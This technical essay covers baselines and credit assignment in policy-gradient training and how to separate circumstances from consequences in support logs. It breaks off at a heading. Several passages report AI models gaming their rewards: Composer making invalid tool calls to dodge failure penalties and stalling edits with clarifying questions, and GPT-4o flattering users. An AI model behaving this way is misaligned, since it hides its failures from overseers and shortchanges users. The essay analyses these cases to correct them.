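A baseline may also use information from after the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with children she has never met. Alice makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the baseline for an evenly matched game is 0, and training with it would make everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is close to 1, so Alice gets almost no credit.

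This is fair because Alice did not make Megan a strong player. A baseline that used Megan's goals instead of her skill would be less fair, because some of those goals might have come from Alice's passes.

Two theorems make the distinction exact. Let φ be any information from later in the conversation, and let V(x, φ) be the average reward given the history and φ. If φ is independent of the action given the history, written A ⊥ φ | x, then the advantage

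R − V(x, φ)

gives the correct gradient on average. Its mean square is also no larger than that of R − V(x), so the extra information can only make the advantage less noisy. If φ does depend on the action, the baseline needs a correction factor:

R − [π(A | x) / P(A | x, φ)] × V(x, φ)

P(a | x, φ) is the probability that the agent sent reply a, given x and φ. The formula requires that φ never rule out a reply the agent could have sent. When φ is independent of the reply, knowing φ does not change the reply's probability, so the factor equals one.

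### A baseline that leaves nothing to learn

Suppose the agent chooses between a clear and a vague reply. The clear one resolves the customer's problem with probability 0.8 and the vague one with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for a resolved problem and 0 otherwise. The agent follows a logistic policy and sends the clear reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so both replies are equally likely at first. The score is +0.5 for the clear reply and −0.5 for the vague one, and the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1.

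The table shows the advantage with three baselines. To get the gradient in the last row, we multiply each advantage by its share of conversations and its score, then add the results.

| Reply and result | Share of conversations | Baseline 0.6 | Baseline conditioned on resolution | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, resolved | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Clear, unresolved | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
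| Vague, resolved | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Vague, unresolved | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The average reward over all conversations, 0.6, is a sound baseline. A baseline conditioned on resolution is 1 when the agent has resolved the problem and 0 when it has not. This baseline always equals the reward, so the advantage is zero in every row and the agent learns nothing.

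The correction works because whether a conversation was resolved gives information about which reply it had. Two-thirds of resolved conversations had the clear reply, so the clear reply's factor is 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 and the vague reply's is 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5. Among resolved conversations, the advantage becomes 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 for the clear reply and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the vague one, and the gradient returns to 0.1.

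This remedy is awkward in practice because developers who know that two-thirds of the successes followed the clear reply already know that it works better. If they estimated the share at one half, both factors would equal one and the gradient would be zero again. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar ratio and estimates the probability by giving the language model the task's outcome. The resulting credit depends on how accurately the model estimates which action probably came before that outcome.

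*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits an agent's total reward into its average, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of chance. For a clear reply that resolves the problem, the split is 1 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2. The baseline of 0.6 removes only the average, while a baseline conditioned on resolution also removes the 0.2 that the agent earned and the 0.2 due to chance.

With other causes of success in play, this baseline can even reverse the update. In the earlier example with easy and hard problems, the new version earned 0.25 stars more than the old one because it resolved more problems, many of them hard. Suppose developers are training an agent that behaves like either version with equal probability. The correct gradient towards the new behaviour is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Resolved conversations average 4.52 stars across both versions, which is 0.12 more than the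 new version's successes earn and 0.18 less than the old version's. Unresolved ones average 2.8 stars with both. The expected update is therefore

0.375 × (−0.12) × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.18 × (−0.5) = −0.045

and training would gradually produce the agent that solves fewer problems.

Mesnard and colleagues tested the danger in a simulation. An agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number. Its reward fell with the square of its error and included random noise. The agent then received feedback that mixed the original number, its choice and the noise. A baseline that used this feedback without restriction would drive the advantage to zero, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

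Their method trains a network to guess the agent's action from the later information, and penalises the baseline's input for making the guess easier. With a strong penalty, the agent coped with noise that badly hurt an ordinary policy gradient. A weaker penalty sharply reduced its performance. Performance also dropped when there was almost no noise, because a little information about the action still leaked into the baseline, which then treated some of the action's effect as chance.

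### Subtracting the effect of an outage

A network outage can also come after the reply and change the rating, but the reply doesn't cause it. Suppose an outage occurs in half of all sessions and lowers the rating by two stars. Without an outage, a clear reply gets 4.4 stars and a vague one gets 4.0, and the agent again sends each half the time.

| Reply | Network | Stars | Minus the overall average (3.2) | Minus the average for that network state |
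|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Working | 4.4 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Clear | Outage | 2.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Vague | Working | 4.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Vague | Outage | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Both baselines give a gradient of 0.1 on average. With the overall average as the baseline, a single conversation contributes either +0.6 or −0.4, and training on a clear reply given during an outage makes clear replies less likely. With a separate average for each network state, every conversation contributes exactly 0.1. If real ratings also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one star, using separate averages halves the variance of the update, so the company needs half as many conversations for the same precision.

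The outage record must be independent of the agent. If the agent tells customers to restart their routers and the log counts each restart as an outage, the agent's replies partly cause the recorded outages, and subtracting the effect of those outages would hide the harm done by bad advice.

The theorem for such cases predates the football example. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) covers agents whose rewards depend on a stream of outside events, such as jobs arriving at a data centre. It proves that a baseline can use the whole future stream without biasing the gradient, provided the stream does not depend on the agent's states or actions. The agent cannot see future events when it acts, but the developers can record them and use them in the baseline afterwards.

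In the simplest simulation by Mao and colleagues, an agent sent each arriving job to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs could make a good choice look terrible. A baseline that accounted for the arrivals cut the variance of the gradient fiftyfold and raised the reward in testing by 33%. In simulated robot tasks with random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, the gains in reward from such baselines ranged from 25% to a factor of three. They learned these baselines efficiently by running the agent several times against the same sequence of events. A support company could do this in a simulator, but it can't repeat the same outages with live customers.

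Developers can also remove an outside influence from the reward before training begins. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that if the reward is the sum of two terms and the agent can't affect one of them, a policy that is optimal without that term is also optimal with it.

### Indifference to a customer's mood

Suppose developers worry that some customers are simply in a bad mood, so they define an adjusted reward as the star rating minus 0.8 times the customer's mood at the end of the chat. In the earlier example, the curt version lost 0.8 stars by worsening customers' moods. The adjustment adds those 0.8 stars back, so curt and polite replies get the same adjusted reward.

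If curtness has any other advantage, the adjusted reward is no longer neutral but higher for curt replies. Suppose curt replies also save time, which raises the rating by 0.1 stars. The true effect of curtness is then −0.7 stars, but its effect on the adjusted reward is +0.1, so training would make the agent curt.

A serious argument for ignoring mood on purpose is that an agent rewarded for improving users' mood may learn to flatter them, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that incentive. They call a variable, such as a person's preferences, *delicate* if developers struggle to say what it should be and an agent could easily manipulate it. Their method rewards only the part of an action's effect that does not run through the delicate variable.

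In one example, an agent is on its way to an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

This calculation differs from subtracting the observed mood. Farquhar and colleagues set the delicate variable to the value it would have had after some default action, and they require that this value not depend on what the agent did. Mood observed at the end of a chat doesn't meet that requirement, because the agent's actions affect it. Their target resembles the natural direct effect, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate it beyond a single step.

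Even a correct calculation removes only the incentive to change the variable. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service where users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and preferences drifted even with random recommendations. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that an agent is unlikely to do harm if it isn't trying to change the variable. A customer's mood in a support chat is probably not stable, because a careless reply can easily spoil it. An agent trained this way would have no reason to avoid upsetting customers, just as it would have no reason to flatter them.

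### Episodes left out of training

The best evidence from a deployed product involves dropping cases, a simpler form of conditioning. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they originally discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a negative reward. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

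This happened because discarding an example has the same effect on the policy gradient update as giving it an advantage of zero. Suppose success gets a reward of +1, failure gets −1 and the baseline is 0. On a task where the model succeeds one time in five, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so a discarded attempt is the better choice. If a broken call were scored −1 like any other failure, honest attempts would again be better on average.

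A second flaw in Composer's reward had a similar effect. Part of the reward depended on the code the model edited, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until the developers changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred, and this is one company's account of its own product. Still, both problems arose with real users, and the explanation fits the mathematics.

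Training runs outside deployed products give more mixed results. Some developers discard *overlong* responses, which reach the length limit before giving an answer, to avoid penalising sound reasoning for its length. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that the share of overlong responses rose when its developers tried this. They went back to giving such responses a negative reward, which reduced repetition. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), the same filter made responses longer with a limit of 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) but shorter with a limit of 8,000, where it was also more helpful.

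*Search More, Think Less* filters out runs that failed because of connection timeouts or server errors, along with runs that were too long or used up the maximum number of turns. Server errors usually have causes outside the agent, so dropping those runs should do little harm, although an agent that makes more requests will encounter more errors. The length of a run, however, is a consequence of what the agent did. The developers say the filter stabilised training, but dropping long runs also removes the penalty for never finishing.

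GRPO also brings length into the update by dividing each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favours shorter answers when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with GRPO produced much longer wrong answers than correct ones. Hard questions may also have contributed, since they tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong.

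### Running the same episode with a different decision

Several methods published in 2026 change a decision and rerun the rest of the episode to estimate what that decision contributed. This avoids choosing a variable to hold fixed, but each method still needs a comparison that does not depend on the action being judged.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The method stores the random numbers the language model used to pick its words, replaces one decision, and reuses the numbers for everything that follows. The difference in reward between the two runs then mostly reflects that decision. The proof that this difference is an unbiased estimate of the decision's credit assumes that the search tool always returns the same result for the same request. Imperfect matching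 of the random numbers makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The method gave credit with the wrong sign to 6.9% of decisions, compared with 21.7% for reruns that used fresh random numbers. Across seven question-answering tests, a small model's average score rose from 37.4% with ordinary GRPO to 42.7%, and a larger model's rose from 42.0% to 46.5%. The method generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but the extra computation does not explain the gain, since GRPO with twice its usual tokens reached only 38.1% and 42.7%.

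What the alternative decision may depend on is the central concern of Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. If a system chose, for each action, an alternative known to be slightly worse, every action would look good. They therefore draw the alternative using only the history before the decision, and prove that a reference value B(h, a) that depends on the action a as well as the history h adds this term to the gradient:

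−E[Σ ∇ log π(a | h) × B(h, a)]

Rerunning every decision would take a lot of compute, so Meng and colleagues predict the credit d for each one and check a random subset. A decision checked with probability q, whose rerun shows a difference of D, gets credit d + (D − d) / q, while an unchecked decision keeps d. The average is correct even if the predictions are poor, but individual values can be extreme. With d = 0.1, q = 0.2 and D = 1, the credit is 4.6, although no decision's true credit can exceed 1. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, the trained agent gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7% and 36.8% of the time, about four points higher than a method that did the same amount of replay without the correction. The benefit of any single update remained uncertain.

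A decision's value can also depend on the decisions around it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) average each action's contribution over many combinations in which other actions are also replaced, in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged when the replacements are fresh draws from the agent's own policy. In a simulated task where one branch rewarded skill and the other rewarded luck, their method learned more reliably than ten others when the rewards were noisy. Without noise, several older methods matched or beat it. In a second task, which required up to 25 correct steps in a row, only their method still worked beyond ten steps, but it needed 16 extra simulated runs per episode. Both tasks were small simulations, far simpler than a conversation.

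With a team of agents, the comparison can leave out one member. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a "thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "solver" that gives the final answer to a maths problem. They credited the thinker with the pair's reward minus the reward the solver earned alone. This is valid because the solver's lone attempt does not depend on what the thinker wrote. For all four base models, accuracy on the main test was 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model dropped from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

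A support company can restore a search tool to an earlier state, but not a customer. It could rerun chats with a simulated customer, though the simulation may react differently from real people. With real customers, it can randomise the reply and use a baseline computed from the history before that reply, which keeps the expected update correct without any reruns.

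## How to tell circumstances from consequences in interaction logs

A support log may hold dozens of fields, and an analyst has to decide which of them describe the agent's circumstances and which the agent helped to produce. Four steps, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Name the treatment and the moment at which it happened.
2. Ask of each field whether a different agent, or a different reply, could have changed it.
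3. Check when the log recorded the field, and from what text.
4. Test the doubtful fields against the data.

The test comes last because it is easy to pass by accident, and it should not overrule a clear answer from the earlier steps.

### Before any test

If the broadband company compares versions, treatment happens at the coin toss. If it compares replies at turn 4, treatment happens just before the agent starts writing that reply. The analyst also has to know which model a name refers to. Kireyev pinned each model from one of the two data sources to a single dated snapshot, because a provider can change the model behind a general name without changing the name.

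For the second step, it helps to imagine an extreme agent, such as one that insults every customer or stops replying after one message. If that agent could have changed a field, the field is post-treatment, even if a realistic agent might change it only slightly.

Fields that merely follow from another consequence are bad controls. The computing cost of a chat doesn't influence the customer's rating, but it rises with the length of the chat, which is a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator. Consequences of the rating are bad controls too. If a manager phones customers who gave one star, adjusting for the phone call biases the estimated effect of the version, unless the version has no effect. A few consequences are harmless, such as the name of the data centre that serves the new version, if it affects nothing else.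 But adjusting for them can only reduce precision, so in a randomised trial the analyst can leave out all consequences without identifying the harmless ones.

The third step catches fields with misleading names. For example, the agent can influence "device", even though it sounds like a fact about the customer. Some customers start on a laptop and switch to a phone when the agent sends them to look at the router. The first device is exogenous, but many logs store only the last one.

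Running totals are harder to classify. If the company calculates "data used in the past 30 days" at the end of a two-week trial, the figure covers days before and after the coin toss. Epidemiologists have the same problem with obesity and exercise, which affect each other over many years. *Principles of confounder selection* notes that when a study measures the exposure and a covariate at the same time, it can be hard to tell whether the exposure has already affected the covariate. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls this the confounder–mediator dilemma and mentions a common recommendation to report results both with and without adjusting for the covariate. This shows readers how much the results depend on the adjustment, but the true effect may not lie between the two estimates. The company can often avoid the dilemma by using its log to recalculate the total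 up to the day of the toss.

### Illness brought in and illness acquired in hospital

The third step has a precedent in comparisons of hospitals' death rates. Regulators and researchers adjust these rates for how ill the patients were, often using the diagnosis codes on hospital bills. Those codes mix conditions that patients already had when they arrived with complications that arose during their care.

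Suppose ten of a hospital's 100 patients die, when five deaths would be normal for patients in their condition on arrival. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 2.0, which is alarming. If the calculation of expected deaths also includes infections that the patients caught on the ward, the expected number might rise to ten and the ratio fall to 1.0. The hospital then looks average because its own mistakes made its patients look sicker.

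A *present-on-admission* code marks whether the patient already had a condition on arrival. California recorded these codes early, which let researchers rank the same hospitals with and without them. In *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (2006), which covers 648,866 admissions, adjustment without the codes missed 40% of the hospitals that were low performers in bypass surgery when the codes were used, and 33% of those for heart attacks. The codes made little difference for stroke and two kinds of artery surgery. *Impact of the present-on-admission indicator on hospital quality measurement* (2008) used 2.07 million admissions and a different set of quality measures. Of the hospitals rated high-quality without the codes, between 27% (stroke) and 94% (bypass surgery) dropped to a lower class with them.

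These percentages count hospitals that moved from one class to another, which can happen after only a small change in an estimated death rate. Dalton, Glance and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Present-on-admission Indicators on Risk-adjusted Hospital Mortality Measurement*, compared the mortality ratios directly. For 89% of hospitals, ignoring whether conditions were present on admission changed the ratio by no more than a fifth. The model that ignored this timing also predicted deaths better, with a C-statistic of 0.981 against 0.958 (1 means that the model ranks every patient who died as a higher risk than every survivor, and 0.5 is chance). Dalton and colleagues still recommend the model that uses the timing. Complications that arise in the hospital predict death very well, but adjusting for them excuses the hospital for them.

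Discarding every doubtful field can also discard genuine circumstances. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, used to leave out any diagnosis that might be a complication if it appeared only in the current stay. In *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) replaced that rule with codes showing which illnesses were present on admission, which brought back many genuine earlier illnesses. The C-statistic for deaths after a heart attack rose from 0.728 to 0.774. Among ordinary hospitals (excluding small rural ones with special status), 26% moved to a neighbouring fifth of the ranking for heart-attack deaths and 28% for pneumonia deaths, compared with at most 10% for readmissions. Patients can't be randomly assigned to hospitals, so omitting an illness leaves confounding behind. In the company's randomised trial, omitting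 a circumstance only reduces precision, so the analyst can be stricter about which fields to keep.

The accuracy of the admission codes depends on the people who enter them. Triche and colleagues cite two checks against medical records, which found agreement of 74.3% and 93.4%. *Complications and outcomes of hospitalizations for patients with and without Parkinson disease* points out that hospitals have an incentive to mark complications as present on admission, because this lowers their complication rate and makes their patients look sicker. A support agent that fills in a "severity of problem" field at the end of a chat could likewise overstate severity, particularly if developers train it on severity-adjusted ratings. A separate system should set that field before the agent replies.

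### Treating the covariate as an outcome

If the versions were assigned at random, the analyst can test whether a field is a consequence by comparing it between versions, just as they would compare ratings. A difference beyond chance means that the version changed the field, or that something went wrong with the assignment or the recording.

Suppose 430 of the new version's 1,000 customers ended their chat on a phone, against 400 of the old version's 1,000. A *randomisation test* shows how unusual this gap would be if the version had no effect on the device. It compares the observed statistic with the values it would take under other random assignments (*What is a randomization test?*, 2022). The analyst shuffles the version labels among the 2,000 customers thousands of times, keeping 1,000 of each, and recalculates the gap each time. A gap of at least 30 customers in either direction turns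 up in nearly a fifth of the shuffles, so the data are not clear evidence that the version affects the device.

That result doesn't show that the device is exogenous. If the new version makes three in every hundred customers switch to their phones, a test of this size will detect the change only a little more than a quarter of the time. A test with 10,000 customers per version would almost always detect it.

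A confidence interval is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. The 95% interval for the difference in device use between versions runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points. By the identity used for conversation length, adjusting for the device in a regression shifts the estimated effect of the version by this difference times the slope of the rating on device. If phone users give half a star less than computer users of the same version, a true difference of 7 points would shift the estimate by less than 0.04 stars. The company might accept that risk, or it could adjust for the first device instead.

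The test can also produce false positives. With 40 fields and the usual 5% threshold, about two will appear to differ even if the version affects none of them. If such a field was set before the version was randomly assigned, the difference is due to chance, and adjusting for the field is harmless and often helpful.

A larger sample doesn't help if the agent's effects cancel out. Suppose half of each version's 1,000 customers are beginners and half are experienced. The old version frustrates 50% of each group. The new version explains everything slowly, so it frustrates 20% of the beginners but 80% of the experienced customers. Frustration lowers a customer's rating by one star, and experienced customers rate half a star lower whether or not they are frustrated.

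| Customer | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 2.75 stars (500 conversations) | 2.60 stars (500) | −0.15 |
| Calm | 3.75 stars (500) | 3.90 stars (500) | +0.15 |
| All | 3.25 stars (1,000) | 3.25 stars (1,000) | 0 |

Exactly half of each version's customers are frustrated, so the test detects no difference in frustration between versions. The adjusted average is still correct, since adjusting for a covariate with the same distribution under both versions doesn't change it. The new version raises beginners' ratings by 0.3 stars and lowers experienced customers' ratings by 0.3, but the rows misleadingly suggest that it suits calm customers and annoys frustrated ones. An analyst who compares customers with equal experience and equal frustration will find no difference in any group and miss both effects.

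The company can uncover this by repeating the test within groups it defined before the toss. Among beginners, 250 of 500 are frustrated with the old version and 100 of 500 with the new one. If nothing recorded before the toss separates the customers the agent calms from those it upsets, no comparison of the two versions will reveal the problem. Equal response rates can likewise hide differences in who leaves a rating, as *The Online Laboratory* (2010) and *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) point out. A null result therefore doesn't justify treating a field as a circumstance if the agent could plainly have changed it.

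### Predicting the agent's reply

For a single reply, the equivalent test is whether a field helps predict what the agent did, once the history is known. A field that doesn't help meets the condition that Mesnard and colleagues set for using later information in a baseline.

Of the 800 customers who were frustrated at turn 3, 600 got an apology at turn 4 and 200 got a plain reply. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second say thank you at turn 5, 350 customers do so in total. Of these, 86% got an apology, compared with 67% of the other 450 and 75% of all 800. Whether a customer said thank you helps to predict the reply, so this variable fails the test. If a network outage at turn 6 affects a tenth of each group, the chance of an apology is 75% with or without the outage, so the outage passes.

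Mesnard and colleagues measure the information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Σ P(a | x) × [log P(a | x) − log P(a | x, φ)], summed over the possible replies a

Here x is the history and φ is the field under test. Averaged over customers, the divergence is zero only if the field and the reply are independent given the history. In the example, it is 0.027 for the thanks and 0 for the outage. With real text, the analyst trains a model to predict the reply from the history and the field, then checks on conversations not used for training whether it predicts more accurately than the history alone. For an AI agent, the prediction from the history alone is easy to get, because P(a | x) is the agent's own policy and software can often read the probabilities directly.

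A field can fail the test because it influenced the reply. In an earlier example, the agent apologised to 63% of the annoyed customers and 88% of the furious ones, but the analyst's file labelled them all "frustrated". The finer label, annoyed or furious, predicts the reply and belongs in the adjustment because it is part of the history. The analyst has to use timing to tell which case applies. If the field was set before the reply, failing the test means that the analyst's summary of the history was too coarse. If it was set afterwards, the field may be a consequence of the reply, or it may reflect something in the history that the summary omitted. Either way, the analyst should go back to the history before using the field.

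As with the comparison of versions, passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A variable may pass because the prediction model is too crude to find a connection, or because the agent's effects on different customers cancel each other out.

### When customers choose the version

Comparing covariates between versions depends on random assignment. Without it, a difference in conversation length may reflect only who chose which version. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of readers who like concise prose, pick a model known for it and then rate it highly.

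Their remedy combines a small randomised experiment with a replay of each model on stored requests. The experiment measures how people rate a given output for a given request when they have not chosen the model. The replay shows which outputs each model tends to produce. Averaging the ratings over those outputs gives the model's value, and Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this is correct if, among other things, the model affects the rating only through its output. The large log can make the estimate more precise, but the causal comparison does not depend on it. The proof covers single replies and fails for longer exchanges because the user's reactions shape later outputs. The broadband company can still use randomisation, by assigning a few per cent of customers at random and testing its doubtful fields on them.

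Self-selection also creates a problem for fields whose values were clearly set before the customer chose a version. Suppose 2,000 customers choose between two equally good versions. Half of the customers are gadget enthusiasts, and 80% of them pick the new version, compared with 20% of the others. Independently of this, half of the customers have a bad line and give 3 stars, while the rest give 4. The log shows who used the chat often in the month before the choice. Enthusiasts used it often because they enjoy it, customers with a bad line because they needed help, and nobody else used it often.

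| Chats in the month before | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 3.17 stars (600 customers) | 3.44 stars (900) | +0.28 |
| Rarely | 4.0 stars (400) | 4.0 stars (100) | 0 |
| All | 3.5 stars (1,000) | 3.5 stars (1,000) | 0 |

The raw comparison is right, and adjusting for earlier chats makes the new version look 0.21 stars better. Any frequent chatter who isn't an enthusiast must have a bad line, and most of those customers chose the old version. The earlier chats are a collider, even though they happened before anyone chose anything:

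version ← enthusiasm → earlier chats ← bad line → rating

Statisticians call this *M-bias*, because the diagram forms an M when the two hidden causes are drawn at the top. Researchers have long disputed whether it matters in practice. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advised adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment, while Judea Pearl and others warned that this can create bias. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues still considered the question open.

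Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the size of the bias for linear models. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of one, it is

bias = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

where a and b are the correlations of the first hidden cause with the treatment and the collider, and c and d are those of the second hidden cause with the collider and the outcome. Four correlations of 0.2 give −0.0016, and four of 0.3 give −0.0082. Multiplying four fractions leaves very little. The example above needed correlations of about 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1 to produce a visible error.

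Ding and Miratrix also let the two hidden causes be related, as two traits of the same person often are. The raw comparison is then biased too. When all the correlations are 0.2, the adjusted comparison has 71% as much bias as the raw one. They conclude that adjusting for an earlier variable is generally the better choice. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) cites simulation studies that mostly agree, except when the dependence is strong and non-linear.

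That seems a sensible default for a log in which customers chose their version. The analyst should depart from it only with a specific and strong M in mind, and even then there may be a better remedy. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* considers a collider that is also a confounder, which leaves bias whether or not the analyst adjusts for it, and suggests finding a stand-in for one of the hidden causes. Adding a measure of line quality to the adjustment above removes the false advantage. Assigning versions by coin toss removes the problem altogether, because enthusiasm can no longer influence which version a customer gets.

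### Early records that are too weak

More often, early records contain too little information. When the company sent most hard tasks to the new version, adjusting for difficulty turned a raw difference of −0.42 stars into the true +0.3. Now suppose the routing software rated difficulty using a line test that the analyst never sees, and the analyst has only a label, based on the customer's first message, that is wrong for one task in five.

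| Task, as labelled from the first message | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.13 stars (680 conversations) | 3.90 stars (320) | −0.23 |
| Hard | 3.60 stars (320) | 3.37 stars (680) | −0.23 |

The label is exogenous and right 80% of the time, but adjusting for it removes only about a quarter of the confounding and leaves the estimate with the wrong sign. A difficulty label from the full transcript might be more accurate, but the agent would have influenced it. The solution is to record what the routing software used, which here is the result of the line test. The analyst then doesn't need to judge difficulty from the customer's words.

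Kireyev's study of refusals has a similar gap. On one of the two services, users could adjust how random the model's replies were, but the log didn't include this setting and first messages wouldn't reveal it. For conversations with matching first messages, Kireyev therefore calculates how much a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of a refusal in one relative to another to overturn each result. He considers a result substantially protected if that multiple is three or more. Readers can then judge whether a hidden factor of that strength is plausible, though the calculation doesn't remove any bias.

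### Counsellors' habits and their callers' troubles

The fullest attempt to separate circumstances from consequences in conversation logs is a study of human agents. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. They asked whether the service could get better results by giving more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing long messages or using positive language.

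They call the quantity of interest the *allocation effect*. For counsellors J and K with tendencies τ(J) and τ(K), it is the expected difference in outcome if J rather than K takes a conversation:

allocation effect = E[Y | T = τ(J)] − E[Y | T = τ(K)]

The analysis used each counsellor's first 80 conversations, for the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many. The first outcome was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second outcome was whether the conversation reached a proper close, as 72% did, or ended because the texter stopped replying.

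Simply comparing conversations is nearly useless for telling circumstances from consequences. Properly closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0, but abandoned conversations are short because the texter left. Counsellors also used more positive language in conversations that texters found helpful, but this may be because those texters had easier problems.

Averaging over each counsellor's conversations leaves two sources of bias. The first is assignment, because counsellors choose their shifts and different people write in at different hours. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m., so a counsellor who works at night will look good at closing conversations. But within a shift, the service assigns texters to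 counsellors more or less at random, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only within the same six-hour block, on the same day of the week, in the same three months. Because they knew what determined the assignment, they did not need to measure how distressed each texter was.

The second source is the conversation itself. A counsellor says "you're welcome" after a texter says thank you, so the phrase goes with good outcomes whatever the counsellor's habits. Averages don't cure this. Suppose two counsellors are identical, but by luck 48 of J's 80 texters are friendly and only 32 of K's. J's messages will be warmer and J's ratings higher, and warmth will seem to work. Zhang and colleagues broke this link by measuring each counsellor's behaviour in every second conversation and the outcomes in the others. J's lucky draw in one half says nothing about the draw in the other half, whereas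 a real habit appears in both. (Splitting alone would not have dealt with shifts, since a night worker meets night-time texters in both halves.)

Several apparent effects shrank or vanished. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at closing them, but most of that association disappeared after the split, and the rest was no longer significant within shifts. Positive language also mainly reflected the texters and the course of the conversation. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words held up better as predictors of helpful ratings.

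Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was useful by measuring habits in each counsellor's first 40 conversations and predicting which of two counsellors on the same shift would do better in the next 40. For ratings, the prediction was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 53.1% for a prediction from past ratings. For proper closes, predictions from habits were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also simulated giving every conversation in a shift to the top quarter of counsellors, as judged by their habits. The share of helpful ratings improved in 74% of 55 shifts, but there was no significant gain in proper closes.

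The gains are modest, and the simulation assumes that the chosen counsellors could take on the extra work without getting worse. Assignment was also not quite random, because the service gives priority to texters who are clearly suicidal, and experienced counsellors sometimes handle several conversations at once. Fewer than a third of the texters gave ratings. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how often a counsellor gets rated and how favourably, which is reassuring about counsellors but doesn't show what the texters who gave no rating thought.

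The split also leaves some effects mixed together. A counsellor who is good at keeping texters engaged will have longer conversations in both halves, so length could still be a result of success. An allocation effect also reflects all of a counsellor's habits together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one habit. Zhang and colleagues caution that telling every counsellor to write more might achieve nothing if long messages are only a sign of eloquence.

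A company with many versions of an AI agent could use the same design to find out whether, for example, wordier versions earn better ratings. Unlike a counselling service, it can assign customers to versions at random and measure each version's habits on a fixed set of test messages, so customers' behaviour doesn't affect that measurement.

### Common fields in a support log

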